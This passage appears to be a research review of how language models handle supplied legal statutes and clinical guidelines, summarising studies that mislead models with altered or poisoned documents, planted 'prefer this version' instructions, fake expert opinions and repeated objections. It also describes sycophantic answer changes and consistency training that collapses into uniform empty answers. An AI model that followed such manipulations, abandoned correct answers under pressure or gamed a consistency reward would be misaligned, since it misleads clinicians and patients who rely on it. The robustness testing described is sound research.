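To answer the nurse's question about torvexine, a model only has to find the right sentence and compare two numbers. With statutes and clinical guidelines, it usually also has to decide whether the facts of a case meet a rule's conditions, often when several similar rules seem to fit. A model can quote a statute correctly and still apply it to a case the statute does not cover. Experts may also disagree about the right answer, and two official documents can conflict without either being wrong.

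### Misleading additions to Chinese criminal cases

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *J&H*, gave models the facts of Chinese criminal cases and four possible charges. One charge was correct, and the other three were charges legal professionals easily confuse with it. The researchers then changed the input in ways meant to leave the correct charge the same.

They treated a legal decision as having three parts: a rule, the facts, and a conclusion that follows from applying the rule to the facts. One of their examples concerns a factory worker who broke safety rules and started a fire that destroyed equipment. The correct charge is negligently causing a serious accident, and a similar but wrong one is arson. For a case like this, the changes work as follows:

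- Changes to the rule supply the statute on serious accidents, which should help, or the statute on arson with a note that the model can refer to it. Another version asks whether the defendant committed arson or some other crime.
- Changes to the facts replace words with synonyms, add elements of arson after the description of the case, or add scene-setting such as "It's a dark night, a perfect time for murder." The elements of a crime are who committed it, their state of mind, what they did and what interest the law protects.
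- Changes to the conclusion add that the worker had committed arson before, or that someone thinks the worker committed arson this time. That person can be anyone from a pupil to a judge.

The table gives accuracy on 3,323 questions for three of the five models. Farui is a Chinese model built for legal work, and the version of Llama 3 in the table had extra training in Chinese.

| Change | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 | Farui |
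|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.9% | 84.9% |
| Right statute supplied | 79.8% | 83.4% | 88.8% |
| Statute for a similar crime supplied | 62.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Similar crime named in the question | 51.9% | 50.4% | 75.8% |
| One ordinary word replaced with a synonym | 67.1% | 68.8% | 84.7% |
| Legal terms replaced with everyday synonyms | 66.6% | 67.0% | 84.5% |
| Legal terms replaced with legal synonyms | 62.3% | 61.3% | 80.3% |
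| Elements from a similar crime's statute added | 59.6% | 43.0% | 74.6% |
| "Dark night" sentence added | 66.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| Earlier similar crime mentioned | 66.0% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| Pupil's wrong opinion added | 54.7% | 42.3% | 74.3% |
| Judge's wrong opinion added | 47.8% | 37.9% | 55.5% |

Supplying the right statute raised the accuracy of all five models by 4 to 16 percentage points. When given the statute for a similar crime instead, GPT-3.5 lost less than 5 points, while Llama 3 was much easier to mislead and lost about 21. A model could gain from the right statute without any legal reasoning by picking the charge that matched it. A model that did only that would get every question wrong with the wrong statute, so GPT-3.5 must usually have relied on something else.

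Legal synonyms lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 points, while everyday synonyms for the same terms lowered it by about 1 point at most. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models cannot reliably tell legal concepts apart. But some of the swaps may have changed the meaning. In English law, for instance, "negligently" and "recklessly" look like synonyms but describe different states of mind, and the difference can decide the charge. Legal experts chose the synonyms, which makes such mistakes less likely, but a legal near-synonym is still more likely to change the meaning than an everyday one.

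Similarly, if the added elements read as part of the facts, a case that now includes the state of mind and conduct required for arson may really be arson. The large drops for this change are therefore weaker evidence of faulty reasoning than the drops caused by a pupil's opinion, which adds no facts about the crime.

### The remedies that Hu and colleagues tried

The researchers tested three remedies against the added elements. They measured the result with the *performance drop ratio*, the share of the original accuracy that a model loses:

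performance drop ratio = 1 − (accuracy after the change ÷ accuracy before it)

For GPT-3.5, a fall from 67.1% to 59.6% gives a ratio of 11.2% (the fall divided by the starting figure). The figures below are for elements taken from the statute for a similar crime.

| Remedy | Baichuan2 | ChatGLM3 | Llama 3 | Farui |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 12.3% | 36.7% | 12.1% |
| Closest statute supplied | 15.8% | 5.4% | 12.6% | 11.5% |
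| Step-by-step reasoning through the elements | 33.4% | 10.7% | 33.7% | 15.1% |
| Two example cases | 3.2% | 6.2% | 33.1% | 27.3% |

Supplying the statute closest to the facts helped all four models, though Farui only slightly. That statute will often be the one for the correct charge, so it may have helped partly by pointing to the answer. Telling the models to reason through the elements made little difference. The paper states that example cases did not make models more robust, but in its results they helped three models, one of them greatly, and made Farui much worse.

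All of these models are old, and the strongest current ones would probably choose the right charge far more often.

### A newer legal test

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on Chinese criminal law. They built on Hu and colleagues' work but, like Niu and Bansal, also included changes that should alter the answer, such as making an intentional act negligent or raising the amount stolen above a legal threshold. GPT-5.2 had to list the statutes that applied, which is harder than choosing one of four charges.

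By the paper's definitions, GPT-5.2 changed its list in about 74% of cases where the facts had changed in a way that mattered. It also changed its list in about 94% of cases where the researchers added misleading text that should have made no difference, such as inapplicable statutes, irrelevant expert opinions and instructions to reach a particular verdict. Fewer than 1% of the originally correct lists stayed correct.

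These figures overstate how often GPT-5.2 was misled about the main charge, because adding or dropping a single statute counts as a change, and a model may do that between two runs on the same case. The score for changes that matter can overstate success, because it counts any change to the list of statutes, even a change to a wrong list. A separate score for whether the new statutes were right was 69%.

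Prompts modelled on the remedies in *J&H* hardly helped. GPT-5.2 kept the same list in 6% of the misleading cases without them, 4% with step-by-step reasoning and 7% with worked examples.

Chen and colleagues had more success with LexGuard, a system in which a logic program, rather than the language model, makes the final decision. LexGuard first translates statutes into formal conditions. One copy of the model then argues for the prosecution and another for the defence, each extracting facts from the case, and the logic program checks which statutes' conditions those facts meet. LexGuard kept the same list in 26% of the misleading cases, which is better but still low.

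The researchers also tested groups of easily confused statutes, such as theft and fraud. When at least one statute in a group applied, GPT-5.2 selected exactly the right ones 59% of the time and LexGuard 89%. GPT-5.2 left out a statute that applied in 39% of cases and chose a similar but wrong one in only 6%. A multiple-choice test like *J&H* cannot reveal such omissions because the model only has to choose one charge.

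### Whether a model should ignore a judge

Both studies count it as an error if a model changes its answer because of an expert's opinion. In *J&H*, ignoring the opinion is always the better choice because the researchers made every opinion wrong, but the model has no way to infer that.

Suppose a model chooses the right charge 67% of the time, as GPT-3.5 did, a judge does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong charges. When they disagree, the judge is right about 77% of the time and the model about 17% of the time. If accuracy is the only goal, the model should usually switch to the judge's answer.

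That reasoning does not justify every drop in accuracy. A pupil's opinion is worth very little, yet it lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 12 points, compared with 19 for a judge's. Farui's accuracy fell by 11 points with a pupil's opinion and 29 with a judge's, which suggests that it gave more weight to authority than GPT-3.5 did. The comparison is slightly uncertain because the paper's list of changes swaps the sentences for lawyers and judges, probably by mistake, but lawyers' opinions also did more harm than pupils', so the pattern holds either way.

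Some judicial opinions are also part of the law. According to *CALRK-Bench* (2026), a test based on Korean law, changes in precedent act as binding rules for interpreting statutes. A sentence saying that "a judge thought" something isn't binding, since it gives no court, case or reasons. But a model trained to disregard all judges' views could fail when the supplied text includes a ruling it must follow.

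Whether a detail is a distractor depends on the question, and earlier crimes are another example. Hu and colleagues point out that under Chinese law a person's earlier crimes do not affect the current charge. They can affect the sentence, however, and Chen and colleagues list repeat offending among the facts that should change an answer.

A fairer test would include both correct and incorrect opinions and tell the model how to treat them. If the model is told to decide from the facts and the statute alone, following the judge's opinion is clearly a mistake.

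### Cases on which careful readers disagree

Some questions about a supplied text have no single correct answer. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation unit. The question is whether ordinary English speakers would consider the unit an accessory. The researchers compared the model's answers with answers from 1,338 people.

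Each question appeared in nine forms. Some changed only the layout, for example by ending with "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?" Others asked whether the person was not covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement that the person was covered. A consistent model has to give the opposite answer to these negative forms, so a tester must compare the decisions about coverage rather than the words "yes" and "no".

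The 15 models, which included GPT-4, often reached different conclusions when the form of the question changed. Their answers agreed only moderately with people's at best. Some of the forms, such as disagreeing with a negative statement, also confuse people, but swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" barely changes the question. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party to a lawsuit could choose the form that gives the answer it wants.

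*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found that models can give contradictory answers to exactly the same question. The researchers gave a model each of 500 legal disputes 20 times and counted how often it favoured each side. A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured opposite sides, and found no unsound legal analysis.

An unstable answer in such a case may mean that the dispute is close, not that the model misread the law. An outcome that depends on chance is still a problem for the people involved. A model could avoid this by explaining that both sides have a reasonable argument, but not if the test makes it choose one side.

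### Altered documents in law and medicine

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared how models use supplied text in law and medicine. For law, they generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. For medicine, they used MedQA, a set of exam questions about patients. Models answered the questions without supplied text, with suitable text, and with text altered to suggest a wrong answer. In the legal texts, the researchers altered details such as dates, exceptions or which law took priority.

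| Model | Law, closed-book | Law, right text | Law, altered text | Medicine, closed-book | Medicine, right text | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |

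Correct text helped much more in law than in medicine, where the models already answered most questions correctly without it. With altered text, most scores fell below the 25% expected from guessing, so the text was leading models to wrong answers. Altering just a fifth of the text caused much of the drop. A smaller GPT-OSS model then scored 35.7% on the legal questions, compared with 88.4% when the text was correct.

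Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, but their results clearly support this only for the two GPT-OSS models. Four of the seven models tested scored lower with altered medical text than with altered legal text. The texts also came from different kinds of sources, since the legal passages were official documents and the medical ones were background passages written by a language model.

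They also report that larger models are less robust to altered legal text. Llama 3.1 8B did best with altered text, but it also gained least from the correct text, so it may simply have relied less on the supplied text.

The prompt allowed models to disregard text that seemed misleading, but a false starting date for a law can look just like a real amendment, which a model should follow. *LawShift* uses 31 kinds of change to statutes to test how models respond to amended law. It found significant limitations in five leading systems for predicting court judgments.

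### Choosing between two clinical guidelines

A model is more likely to notice an alteration if it can compare the altered text with the original. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 descriptions of hospital patients, each with a clinical question. For each patient, they gave 21 models two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one with a single harmful or misleading change, and told them to choose the more trustworthy one. The models made 10,500 choices in total.

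The models chose the altered guideline 40.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek Reasoner did best, with an error rate of 21.8%, and Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, did worst, at 56.0%. The three models that reasoned before answering averaged an error rate of 28.8%, compared with 42.6% for the rest.

| Change to the guideline | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Safety warning removed | 61.7% |
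| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Warning about unsuitable patients removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong group of patients | 49.9% |
| False claim of authority | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Instruction to prefer this version | 43.8% |
| Invented citation | 39.3% |
| Marked as out of date | 11.9% |

Models were best at spotting a label that marked the guideline as out of date, which requires no medical knowledge. They were worst at spotting missing safety information. In about two thirds of the errors, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent, although one lacked a warning or gave a different dose.

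The breakdown in the table is approximate. The paper's counts for the ten kinds of change add up to 12,002 choices and 5,616 errors, but the study had only 10,500 choices and 4,266 errors. The general pattern may well be right, but small differences between the rows mean little.

The order of the excerpts affected the models' choices more than the content did. Models picked the first excerpt 82.3% of the time when it was authentic and 63.3% of the time when it was altered, so content shifted the choice by 19 percentage points. Moving the authentic guideline excerpt from first place to second lowered the chance of choosing it from 82.3% to 36.7%, a drop of about 46 points. GPT-4o mini picked the first excerpt 95.6% of the time, so content had little effect on its choices.

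Each model saw each pair in only one order. Showing both orders would let the tester distinguish a judgement about the text from a habit of always picking the first excerpt, because a model with that habit would contradict itself on every pair.

The forced choice also makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use. Models could not reject both excerpts or ask for someone to check them, and they never had to answer the clinical question. A model might choose the version without an allergy warning and still avoid recommending the drug because the patient's record mentions the allergy.

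### Whether guidelines make repeated answers more alike

*Guideline-augmented prompting improves comparative preference and response consistency* (Széll, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether supplying guidelines makes a model's answers more stable, using 34 questions about anaesthesia for orthopaedic surgery. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answered each question three times without guidelines and three times with relevant excerpts. The wording stayed the same, so the study measured random variation between runs, not sensitivity to rewording.

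GPT-5.2 compared each pair of the three answers to a question and scored the pair 2 if consistent, 1 if partly consistent and 0 if inconsistent. With guidelines, the share of pairs that scored 2 rose from 66.7% to 80.4% for GPT-5.2's own answers and fell from 80.4% to 78.4% for GPT-4o's.

GPT-5.2's average score rose by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.28. The paper's discussion presents this as a substantial improvement, but the statistical tests do not support that description. With so few questions, chance could explain the difference. The share of inconsistent pairs also rose slightly, from 0% to 2.9%.

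Guidelines could improve answers without making them more alike. The same judge preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of three anaesthetists 79.4% of the time when GPT-4o had no guidelines and 91.2% when it did. The judge also had the guidelines but the anaesthetists did not, so the comparison favours answers that repeat their recommendations.

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, found clearer benefits for accuracy. They asked five models 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without passages retrieved from it. With the passages, the share of answers containing invented content fell from 42% to 4%, according to an automated judge. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, with most of the gain in the weaker models.

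Vollmer and colleagues had planned to rely on ratings by experts who did not know which answers came from models with the guideline. When asked to guess, the experts were right 98.5% of the time. Their ratings could therefore reflect an expectation that those answers would be better, so the researchers based their conclusions mainly on automated measures.

### Challenging an answer without new evidence

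Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a user objects to a model's answer without giving a reason to change it, such as a guideline. Four AI systems answered 237 multiple-choice questions from China's national nursing examination, with no supplied passage. After each answer, right or wrong, the researchers replied, "Your answer is incorrect, please try again." They did this three times in the same conversation.

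| System | Answers changed in the first round | Accuracy before | Accuracy after three rounds | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 31.6% | 86.5% | 72.6% | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.9% | 85.2% | 72.2% | 38 | 17 |
| Sider Fusion | 33.8% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 27 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 70.0% | 60.3% | 41 | 18 |

Sider Fusion is a service that passes each question to one of several models. For Sider Fusion and DeepSeek, the accuracy figures imply about ten more lost answers each than the counts show. All four systems became less accurate.

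Changing an answer after this message is sometimes reasonable. A user who says that an answer is wrong may know something the model doesn't, and "please try again" is also an instruction to give another answer, so the test partly measures obedience. Its results may not carry over to a model with a guideline in its input, because that model can check the objection against the guideline.

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions by presenting possible answers one after another. It separately measured how often models kept a right answer when offered a wrong one and how often they switched when offered the right one. After first declining to answer, some models accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%.

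Testers can also vary how authoritative a challenge seems. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (2025) presented misleading medical text either as plausible clinical evidence or as a knowledge base search result. Comparing the two shows whether a model trusts text more when it appears to have been retrieved.

### When national guidelines disagree

Two genuine guidelines can give different advice because health systems have different priorities and resources. For a suspected stroke, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (2026), Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues wrote 30 patient descriptions for which an American guideline and one from outside the United States recommended different imaging.

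When the prompt did not name a guideline, OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 each followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French made little difference. This shows a strong default but not necessarily an error, since the prompt did not give the patient's country. The use of French did not identify it either, because French is spoken in several countries, and some of the non-American guidelines were British.

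The researchers then told the models which guideline to use. The table gives the share of answers that followed it.

| Model | American guideline, named only | Other guideline, named only | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, full text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |

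Naming a guideline without supplying it is a closed-book test, so the models may not have known what the other guidelines recommended, or they may have known and given the American advice anyway. Supplying the full text removed most of the problem, so the models could generally follow these guidelines when given the text. Mistral Large reached 86.7% with the full text across American and other guidelines together, so the abstract's statement that all models exceeded 90% is wrong.

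With 30 cases in each group, one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Bazerbachi and colleagues ran the web search and full-text tests through the companies' websites and the other tests through their programming interfaces, so different settings may account for some of the improvement. But the gain of 50 points or more from supplying the text is probably too large for settings alone to explain.

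A hospital should therefore give the model its own guideline rather than just name it. A French hospital that only tells a model to follow French guidance could still get American advice, stated with full confidence.

### Consistency, choice of source and applying a rule

The anaesthesia and nursing studies mainly test consistency. One measured whether answers stayed similar when nothing changed, and the other measured whether they stayed the same after an objection unsupported by evidence. The repeated legal disputes and reworded insurance questions also test consistency, though they may have no correct answer to compare with.

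The studies of altered clinical guidelines and conflicting national guidelines test how a model chooses between sources, as do the altered European laws and the opinions of judges and pupils in *J&H*. A model can fail these tests even if it understands every document, because it also has to decide which one it should follow.

The similar charges in *J&H* and the statute lists that GPT-5.2 had to produce come close to testing whether a model can apply a rule, but a wrong charge could still result from trusting the wrong statute or misjudging the facts. Chen and colleagues test this most directly, because they change material facts so that the correct answer changes while the sources stay the same.

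A hospital could test all three with the torvexine protocol. To test consistency, it would repeat and reword the question about the patient with an eGFR of 25. To test the choice of source, it would add an expired version of the protocol with a different limit. To test the use of the rule, it would keep the current protocol and change the patient's eGFR to 35, which should change the answer from 20 mg to 40 mg.

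## What a stable or unstable answer shows about the use of the passage

If a model's answer changes when a tester rewords the question, and the test has no faults, something other than the passage and the question's meaning must have affected the answer. A stable answer shows much less, because a model can give one without using the passage.

### What follows from a changed answer

The argument from a flip has three premises:

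1. If nothing but the passage and the meaning of the question determines a model's answer, the same passage and the same meaning always lead to the same answer.
2. The two wordings mean the same thing, and the model received the same passage with each.
3. The model gave different answers.

If a model answers "20 mg" to the nurse's original question and "40 mg" to a paraphrase, the protocol and the patient's eGFR can't explain the difference, because they were the same each time. Something else must have affected at least one of the answers.

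Before blaming the wording, a tester has to exclude four other explanations:

- Meaning drift: the paraphrase asked a different question, so the second premise is false.
- A different passage: the search found other text for the paraphrase, which also makes the second premise false. Supplying the same passages for every wording rules this out.
- A scoring error: the marks differ but the answers do not, so the third premise is false.
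- Random sampling: all three premises are true, but the "something else" is chance, and the answer might have changed without any rewording.

These explanations can account for most of the flips in a test. Suppose the marks for the original question and its paraphrase differ on 30 of 200 questions. The tester finds that six of the paraphrases changed the meaning and that four flips came from wrong marks, which leaves 20. Repeating the original questions unchanged produces 12 flips by chance. Wording then accounts for only about eight flips, or 4% of the questions instead of the apparent 15%.

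A flip shows only that the passage and the question's meaning did not determine the answer by themselves. The model may still have used the passage, since the 40 mg limit is also in the protocol. The wording may have affected which sentence the model relied on, how it applied the kidney condition, or whether it used parametric knowledge instead.

### Why a stable answer shows less

Stable answers do not show that a model relies on the passage. A model that relies only on the passage gives stable answers, but other kinds of model do too.

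A model's answers may be stable because it answers from memory instead of using the passage. *URAG* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It added ten random documents to the ten that a search had found. The extra documents made little difference on a task that the language model already did well without a search. On two other tasks, they greatly reduced the accuracy and certainty of most of the systems tested.

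A model can also give stable answers if it only matches words or if it misreads the kidney condition the same way every time.

A stable answer can still be evidence of use. How strong the evidence is depends on how often a model that does not use the passage would be stable anyway:

odds of use after a stable answer = odds before × (chance of stability if the model uses the passage ÷ chance of stability if it does not)

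If a model that uses the passage is stable 90% of the time and one that does not is stable 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 3. A stable answer then raises even odds that the model used the passage to 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. Figures like these are plausible for a fictional drug, where a model that ignores the protocol can only guess. With the page on paracetamol, a model that ignores the page will still answer "4 g" almost every time, so the ratio is close to 1 and a stable answer is almost no evidence that the model used the page.

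### Four ways of answering and five tests

A tester can learn more by combining several tests. Suppose the torvexine protocol has been on the hospital's website for years, so a model could have learned it in training. Suppose also that the tester tells four models to answer only from the supplied text and to say so if the text does not give the limit. The first model reads the protocol correctly, and the second relies on memory. The third returns the dose from the sentence that shares the most words with the question. The fourth reads the protocol but overlooks the kidney condition when the question is worded in certain ways.

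The table uses the same distractor (60 mg of caldrenone) and altered protocol (10 mg instead of 20 mg) as before. The irrelevant passage is a page containing only the caldrenone sentence.

| Test | Correct answer | Reads the passage | Relies on memory | Matches words | Reads, but is sensitive to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 40 mg for some wordings |
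| Passage removed | No limit given | No limit given | 20 mg | No limit given | No limit given |
| Distractor added | 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 60 mg | 20 mg |
| Passage altered | 10 mg | 10 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg |
| Irrelevant passage | No limit given | No limit given | 20 mg | 60 mg | No limit given |

Only one of the four models fails the reworded question, and it reads the protocol. The models that rely on memory or match words both pass. If a tester initially considers all four equally likely, the chance that the model reads the protocol falls from one in two to one in three after a pass on the reworded question. Equal starting chances are arbitrary, but the example shows that passing a paraphrase test can count slightly against use of the passage.

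Rewording the question, adding the distractor and altering the passage are together enough to tell all four models apart. Each test catches one faulty model that would look the same as the correctly reading model under the other two tests alone.

The irrelevant passage reveals both a model that relies on memory, which answers 20 mg, and one that matches words, which answers 60 mg. Because the wrong answers distinguish the two, a tester should record each answer as well as whether it was right. The altered passage is still needed, because a model that always replied "No limit given" would pass both this test and the one with the passage removed without reading anything.

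Removing the passage is also no substitute for altering it, because a model that can give the limit from memory may still use the protocol when it is supplied.

Real models probably mix these ways of answering, so a tester should count how often each answer occurs. One efficient way is to supply the altered protocol and ask the question in many wordings. An answer of "10 mg" fits the altered text, "20 mg" suggests that the model answered from memory, and "40 mg" suggests that it overlooked the kidney condition.

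### Success on one test need not predict success on another

Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense (2024) made an early attempt to run such tests side by side in *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems*. They listed what an ideal system should do with an ordinary passage, a passage with a distractor, an altered passage, an irrelevant passage and no passage, and then tested 15 systems. They separated questions that a system could answer without a passage from those it could not, because the ideal response to an irrelevant passage depends on this. In their view, a system that knows the answer should still give it. Otherwise, it should reply that it cannot answer, or at least give the same answer as it did without a passage.

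The table gives accuracy for six small systems on questions they could answer without a passage. SciQ has multiple-choice science questions and MedMCQA has medical ones. For altered passages, the answer in the altered text counts as correct.

| System | SciQ, distractor | SciQ, altered | MedMCQA, distractor | MedMCQA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 71.4% | 66.3% | 61.7% | 53.2% |
| BERT | 56.5% | 63.1% | 75.7% | 56.5% |
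| ALBERT | 55.0% | 69.4% | 41.6% | 39.8% |
| BigBird | 36.7% | 75.2% | 65.5% | 47.9% |
| RoBERTa | 20.0% | 73.4% | 76.6% | 62.1% |
| DistilBERT | 4.0% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 62.5% |

With ordinary passages, all six systems scored between 97% and 99.5% on these SciQ questions, so the standard test hardly distinguished them. The three systems that resisted distractors best also followed altered passages least often. BERT, for example, beat BigBird by about 20 percentage points with distractors but trailed it by 12 with altered passages.

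Shaier and colleagues suggest that systems that attend to everything in the passage are easier to distract but also more likely to use altered facts. That explanation fits SciQ better than MedMCQA, where RoBERTa did best with distractors and second best with altered passages, and ALBERT did worst with both. It is safer to conclude that neither score reliably predicts the other.

The researchers ran a separate search for each system to find the strings of words used as distractors, so DistilBERT's 4% may be partly due to the search working unusually well on it. DistilBERT also generated the replacement answers for the altered passages, which may have helped it on that test. All six systems are far weaker than current models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the reason for running several tests does not depend on them.

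### Training a model to be consistent

A developer can also train a model to give the same answer to every wording. Hamman and colleagues did this with a method they call Con-RAG. For each question, the model being trained answers several paraphrases, several times each. Every answer then earns a *group similarity reward*, which is its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases:

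reward for answer j to wording i = sum of its similarities to all answers to the other wordings ÷ ((n − 1) × g)

Here n is the number of wordings and g is the number of answers to each. The table gives an invented example with three wordings of the nurse's question and two answers to each.

| Wording | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 mg | 40 mg |
| B | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| C | 20 mg | 40 mg |

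Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if identical and 0 otherwise. The first answer to wording A matches three of the four answers to B and C, so its reward is 0.75. The second matches only one, so its reward is 0.25. Training makes answers more likely when their reward is above the average for their wording, so "20 mg" becomes more likely and "40 mg" less likely. The formula uses neither the protocol nor the correct answer, so if the two doses swapped places everywhere in the table, the same calculation would favour "40 mg".

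Hamman and colleagues measure similarity by how many words two answers share. By this measure, "20 mg" and "40 mg" are half alike because both contain "mg", while "20 mg" and "twenty milligrams" have nothing in common. They acknowledge that this penalises harmless differences in wording. They used six paraphrases and four answers to each, which would need 480 comparisons per question. To reduce this to 72, they compared each answer with only three others.

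For questions with short answers, they added a second reward for matching the correct answer. The table gives their results on TriviaQA. Reader consistency again means agreement between the answers when every wording of a question gets the same documents.

| Model | Extra training | Exactly right | Contains the right answer | Whole-system consistency | Reader consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
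| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.0% | 74.0% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Consistency and accuracy | 77.0% | 83.0% | 91.3% | 93.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | None | 42.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% | 75.0% | 84.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Consistency only | 51.5% | 59.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Consistency and accuracy | 60.0% | 68.0% | 81.8% | 89.5% |

Llama improved on every measure, but more than half of its 21-point gain in exact answers came from giving the right answer without other words around it. The share of replies that contained the right answer along with other words fell from 18% before training to 6% afterwards.

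When Qwen was trained only for consistency, with no reward for being right, its whole-system consistency rose by 6 points, but the share of replies containing the right answer rose by only 1 point. The share that exactly matched the right answer rose by 9.5 points, so the training seems mainly to have made the replies shorter and more uniform. Reader consistency fits this explanation, since it rose from 58.6% to 78.7% when measured by shared words, but only from 87.5% to 88.0% when another model judged whether the answers agreed.

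Training can also leave a model much more consistent than accurate. On MuSiQue, the trained Llama's answers agreed with each other 92.7% of the time when the documents stayed the same, but only 23% were exactly right.

### Uniform but empty answers

A model that answers every question with "Please consult the protocol" receives the full group similarity reward. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) gives a short proof that no behaviour can score higher than a fixed answer under a similar reward, which is 1 if two answers match and 0 if they do not. A model that always gives the same answer always receives 1, the maximum. The paper's proposed method avoids this problem by rewarding consistency only when both answers are correct.

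The problem also occurs in practice. In an experiment in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each and was rewarded when its repeated answers to the same question agreed. It came to choose the same letter for most of the questions. In related runs that rewarded the majority answer, a large enough bonus for varied answers prevented the collapse.

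Hamman and colleagues guarded against a collapse into empty answers in two ways. For short answers, they used the accuracy reward. For the open-ended questions in ELI5, they used only the consistency reward but penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to an automated judge, accuracy on ELI5 rose from 74% to 78% for Llama and from 38% to 58% for Qwen, so the models had not collapsed. Qwen's gain is hard to interpret because sampling its tokens partly at random, without any extra training, raised its accuracy from 38% to 52%.

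None of these results shows whether training made the models use the documents more. After training, the gap between Llama's reader consistency and its whole-system consistency on TriviaQA shrank from 10.7 points to 1.7, so changes in the retrieved documents affected its answers much less. The model may have become better at finding the answer in whatever documents it received, or it may have started to rely more on memory. Either change would narrow the gap. Altering the documents would distinguish between these explanations, but Hamman and colleagues did not report such a test.

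Training a model to answer consistently also makes a stable answer weaker evidence that it used the passage. In the earlier calculation, a model was stable 90% of the time if it used the passage and 30% of the time if it did not. Suppose training raises these figures to 98% and 90%. Starting from a 50% chance that the model used the passage, a stable answer then raises that chance to only about 52%, compared with 75% before training. A developer who trains on agreement between paraphrases therefore needs a different test, such as altering the passage, to check whether the model uses it.

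### The case that consistent answers are usually correct

Stability might show that an answer is right, even if it does not show where the answer came from. The usual reasoning is that a question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that can answer correctly should keep giving the same answer, while errors should vary. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) supports part of this reasoning, finding that correct passages made answers more consistent and more often correct.

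Sun, Liu and Shao (2026), in *CQC-RAG*, built a system on this idea. They propose that a correct answer keeps high confidence across different wordings of a question because relevant documents support it, while confidence in an answer based on irrelevant text fluctuates. The system works as follows:

1. A model writes four paraphrases, leaving all names unchanged.
2. For each of the five wordings, a program ranks one shared pool of documents and selects the best five or ten.
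3. Qwen3-8B answers each wording, quoting the sentence that supports its answer.
4. A separate model, Mistral-7B, estimates the probability that each answer and its quotation are valid for each wording.
5. The system chooses the answer with the highest score.

Unlike self-paraphrasing, where the model has every wording in view when it answers, this system answers each wording separately. The score is

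score = μ − 0.5μ × variance

where μ is the average of the five probabilities. An answer with a probability of 0.8 for every wording scores 0.80. An answer with a probability of 1 for four wordings and 0.1 for the fifth has a higher average, 0.82, but its variance lowers the score to about 0.77, so the steadier answer wins. The penalty is always small, though. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), so the penalty cannot exceed 0.5μ²(1 − μ), which is at most about 0.07. The score therefore depends mostly on average confidence.

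Over five runs, the system answered an average of 59.7% of TriviaQA questions and 32.6% of MuSiQue questions exactly right, compared with 49.2% and 12.3% for an ordinary RAG system with the same model. The next table shows results from a single run in which the researchers changed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | TriviaQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.4% | 32.9% |
| Several answers to the original wording instead of paraphrases | 59.9% | 32.5% |
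| Each answer checked against its own wording only | 59.6% | 31.4% |
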